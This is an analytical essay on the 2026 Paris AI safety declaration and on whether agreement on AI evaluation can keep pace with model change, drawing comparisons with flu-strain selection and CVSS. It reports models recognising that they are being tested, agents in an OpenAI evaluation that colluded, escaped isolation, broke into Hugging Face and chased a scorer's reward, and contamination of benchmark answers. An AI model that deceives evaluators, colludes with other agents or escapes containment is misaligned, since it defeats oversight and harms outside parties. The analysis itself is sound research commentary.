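The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Macron wrote that everyone at the meeting had made commitments, in a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But the UK prime minister and the US Treasury secretary took part, and neither country is on Canada's list of signatories. Japan's position is unclear. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the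 first to endorse the declaration, but Canada's list omits it.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories agreed to on independent assessment. Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and will publicly report the models' known risks and limits. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common evaluation framework that draws on the International Network, with special attention to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories will also publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

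This goes further than earlier statements by governments alone, because companies have accepted outside evaluation in the same document. But the reported commitments do not settle who counts as a qualified evaluator, who chooses the evaluators, how much access they get or who decides whether a result is too sensitive to publish. Companies say that too much openness could expose weaknesses or confidential data, while researchers say they cannot test systems rigorously without deep access. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* concludes that, for now, developers keep operational control of oversight.

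The declaration's signatories are relying on the International Network, whose members have not all promised to help. Only two of its ten members, Canada and France, are on the Canadian list, and the UK, which coordinates the Network, is not. The declaration may still influence the Network's work, since the UK and Japan both offered their institutes' expertise. Libnanews (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

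The French announcement included no timetable and no penalties for breaking a commitment. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism is fair, though the public repository could still put some pressure on companies. If OpenAI published a model's results on the common cyber tests and Anthropic did not, buyers and journalists could ask why.

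Most of the follow-up in the days around the meeting was further plans. France prepared a separate charter on children and AI for the Paris Peace Forum, which began the next day. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron said companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before they make models available to children. The UK intends to make AI a priority when it leads the G20 in 2027 and to press for international standards there. The Paris declaration remains open to new signatories.

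## Whether agreement can form while the technology changes

The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration want a common framework for evaluating AI. By the time experts agree on one, developers will probably have released several new generations of models. A sceptic could argue that evaluators will never catch up:

1. Experts reach a consensus when results accumulate, so that each study confirms or corrects earlier ones.
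2. Results accumulate only if the thing studied, and the instruments for studying it, outlast a cycle of study, replication and review.
3. AI models and the tests for them do not last that long.
4. AI evaluation therefore cannot reach the kind of consensus that older fields have.

Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the other two. The third is easier to check than the second because tests have dates.

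### How long two tests lasted

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The hardest, in Tier 4, can take a specialist days. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of it. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 3 of the 48 private problems, or 6.3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the news outlet QbitAI.

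The first and last scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. These errors cannot account for most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all 19 faulty problems and Epoch AI had wrongly marked it down each time, its score should have been at most 46%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but this did not obviously help GPT-5 Pro. Over two runs, it solved 3 of those 28 problems and 5 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

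SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as an improvement on an older benchmark. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. AI companies soon reported scores on it whenever they released a model, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped doing so and advised others to stop too.

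OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many of the problems were faulty. Engineers audited 138 that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests accepted a repair only if it used a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little to measure. Second, models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used release notes it had evidently seen before.

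Tier 4 was useful for 14 months and SWE-bench Verified for 18 months. An international standard usually takes a committee about three years to write, which is long enough for two tests like SWE-bench Verified to be introduced and stop being useful, one after the other.

Experiments with people can become outdated just as quickly. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher, describes a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. METR could not simply repeat the trial when it tried to study tools from late 2025, because participants did not want to do their usual tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

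The third premise is therefore largely true of individual models and of tests at the limit of what models can do. But some findings outlast both. Evaluators with opposing views can accept that models now solve Tier 4's problems. Lessons from the audit of SWE-bench Verified, such as keeping the answers out of training data, will still apply to new coding tests after GPT-5.2 is no longer used.

### Models that recognise a test

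A test can also lose its value while still difficult if models can tell it is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript from ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

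Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The measure compares pairs of transcripts, so a score of 0.89 does not mean that Opus 4.6 spots 89% of tests. The newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' families, so the problem is likely to grow.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence on whether it does. In one study, researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being in a test, which changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. Models often behave more safely when their output states that they are in a test, but this is only a correlation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition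 Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, which may explain part of the conflict.

The same paper mentions an outside evaluator, probably Apollo Research, that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. When Anthropic suppressed one of the model's internal signals for recognising tests, misbehaviour rose moderately. Outsiders usually cannot repeat that check, because it requires access to the model's internals.

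Test recognition strengthens the sceptic's third premise, since newer models can undermine an instrument that was sound when evaluators built it. Yet research on the problem has accumulated. Li and colleagues started from a benchmark that Needham and others published in 2025, kept four of its five main questions and found two biases in it. One bias was that every model they compared rated conversations with Claude as more like ordinary use. A model would therefore look better at spotting tests if most of the ordinary conversations came from Claude. Li and colleagues corrected for this and published their tools. They replicated and improved the earlier work even though the models had changed.

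### Flu strains and software flaws

Experts agree on how to choose the strains for each year's influenza vaccine, even though the viruses keep changing. This contradicts the sceptic's second premise, that experts can reach agreement only if the thing they study stays the same.

The World Health Organization convenes influenza experts twice a year to recommend vaccine strains, in February for the northern hemisphere's next winter and in September for the southern hemisphere's. They meet this early because manufacturers need roughly six months to make the vaccine. Before each meeting, national laboratories collect samples from patients and send some to a few reference laboratories. Scientists there compare the viruses' genes and mix each virus with serum from ferrets that have been infected with a known strain. They dilute the serum in doubling steps until it no longer blocks the virus. If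 blocking the new virus takes serum about eight times as strong as blocking the known strain does, they generally treat the new virus as a different target.

They are sometimes wrong. In 2014 a changed virus spread after the February meeting, and US researchers estimated that the vaccine was only about 19% effective that winter, compared with about 60% in 2010–11. They estimate this from patients who see a doctor with similar symptoms:

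effectiveness = 1 − (odds of vaccination among patients with flu ÷ odds of vaccination among patients without flu)

A failed recommendation did not destroy agreement on the procedure, because scientists could measure the extent of the failure with the method they use every winter.

Security experts have a common way of rating software flaws, although people report tens of thousands of new ones each year. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which an international association called FIRST maintains, gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Analysts answer a fixed list of questions, and version 3.1, from 2019, turns the answers into numbers. For a flaw that affects only the component it is in:

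impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × R × D × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10 (or 0 if there is no impact)

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other letters stand for how the attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to help. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control scores 9.8, or 8.8 if the victim has to click on something first.

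Analysts still disagree about some answers, and FIRST replaced the scoring formula in 2023. Because the score measures only how severe a flaw is, FIRST publishes a separate estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. Researchers can check that estimate against what happens.

Both cases show that the second premise is too strong. Results can accumulate if a procedure and a scale last, even when the things they measure change. But AI evaluators lack several advantages that these fields have:

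| | Influenza strains | Software flaws | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The viruses, each season | The flaws, every day | The models, every few months |
| What lasts | The network of laboratories and the way they compare strains | The questions and the scale, between revisions | General principles of testing, but few tests |
| How experts find their mistakes | They measure how well the vaccine worked | They see which flaws attackers used | They rarely can, because developers hold most records of use |
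| Can it recognise the test? | No | No | Sometimes |

Access also differs, because governments share flu samples, while AI companies decide who may test their models and can change or withdraw them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable model versions among the obstacles to repeating an evaluation. According to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in October 2026 that tests become ineffective relatively quickly, that nobody knows how to compare them meaningfully, and that open models make results easier to reproduce. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it would benefit from their wider use, but she is right about reproducibility.

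Evaluators could keep a set of open models for comparison, as the flu laboratories keep older viruses. Before retiring a test, they could run both it and its replacement on those models so that later readers could relate scores on the two tests. This would give evaluators a longer record of what models can do, though it would not show whether either test predicts harm.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

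A crisis might speed agreement by giving everyone the same evidence to explain. The best recent example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

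Experts learned a good deal that they could not have learned from benchmark scores. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents already had an answer but kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do. People who build very hard tests now have a good reason to give the model an acceptable way to stop.

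They agree on much less. Hardly anyone defends OpenAI's containment, but people draw different conclusions from its failure:

- Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, a security engineer's account, describes a classic failure to isolate hostile code.
- OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports.
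- Observers whom Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes called it the first real case of AI escaping human control.
- Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's story about powerful agents.

Horatau is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, but it would not have removed the models' tendency to cheat and might have kept people from discovering it. Higgins's warning about relying on companies' accounts is fair, since OpenAI supplied most of the evidence. But his claim that the agents were not hacking is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's admission that they ran code on Hugging Face's servers without permission. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still puts the risk of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity close to zero,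 despite the attack on his company.

Companies made promises more readily than experts reached agreement. OpenAI promised to isolate its tests better, monitor models more closely and slow development when safeguards lag behind. Singh notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI also promised evaluators access comparable to that of employees. Companies can make and break such promises without any expert changing their mind. Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said OpenAI's report left open which standards the industry should adopt.

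The terms of the outside inquiry made it harder to agree on causes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says its three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Yet OpenAI itself says the behaviour had emerged in training in May. Outsiders could therefore study the attack but mostly had to accept OpenAI's explanation of its origins. METR has since called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these might take weeks or months, fast enough to help with the next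 generation of models.

The attack seems to have sped up agreement on what happened and on the need for outside scrutiny, but not on what caused the agents' behaviour. The 2008 crisis prompted apparent agreement among economists on stimulus, but that agreement broke down in about eighteen months. A shared reaction to a shock is therefore poor evidence that a consensus will last.

### Faster than tobacco and climate

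Planned Obsolescence argues that scientists could agree on AI's risks sooner than they did on climate change. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and something like a consensus took about eighty years to form. Planned Obsolescence concedes that AI researchers will not have such solid evidence in time, but suggests that rapid progress could speed up agreement, because each new model gives researchers something to test and shows whose predictions were right.

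Tobacco is a similar case. Major studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the US Surgeon General did not accept the link until 1964. Part of the delay was deliberate. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) recalls how tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the danger. She worries that AI companies, which do much of the research on AI safety, have similar incentives, but adds that the analogy has limits because some AI leaders emphasise the risks of their own products.

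Researchers can answer some questions about AI faster than they could about smoking. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, whereas an evaluator can watch a model attempt a network attack in hours. But epidemiologists could count thousands of deaths a year, and cigarettes changed slowly enough for old studies to remain relevant. AI researchers have no series of catastrophes to count, and a failed attack by today's model is weak evidence that its successor would fail. Consensus could therefore form quickly on what models can do and how they behave in tests, but probably much more slowly on how likely a catastrophe is.

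Speed also makes it easier to agree on the wrong thing. Companies adopted SWE-bench Verified within months and treated rising scores as evidence of progress in programming until OpenAI audited the test and found faults in it. If a law had set a pass mark on that test, companies would have had a reason to keep training towards it after the audit.

Hiscott argues that governments should not wait for clear proof of harm. She would start with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to document risky behaviour and monitor how their models affect society. This is a sensible way to address the danger of a hasty consensus, because such rules, like reporting standards, don't commit anyone to a particular test.

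When evaluators need to agree on a particular test, they can give the decision an end date. The flu experts' recommendation lasts for one season, and they can replace it without proving that it was a mistake. Evaluators who agree on a test for AI agents could likewise list the models it covers and let the agreement lapse after a year unless they had checked the test on newer models.
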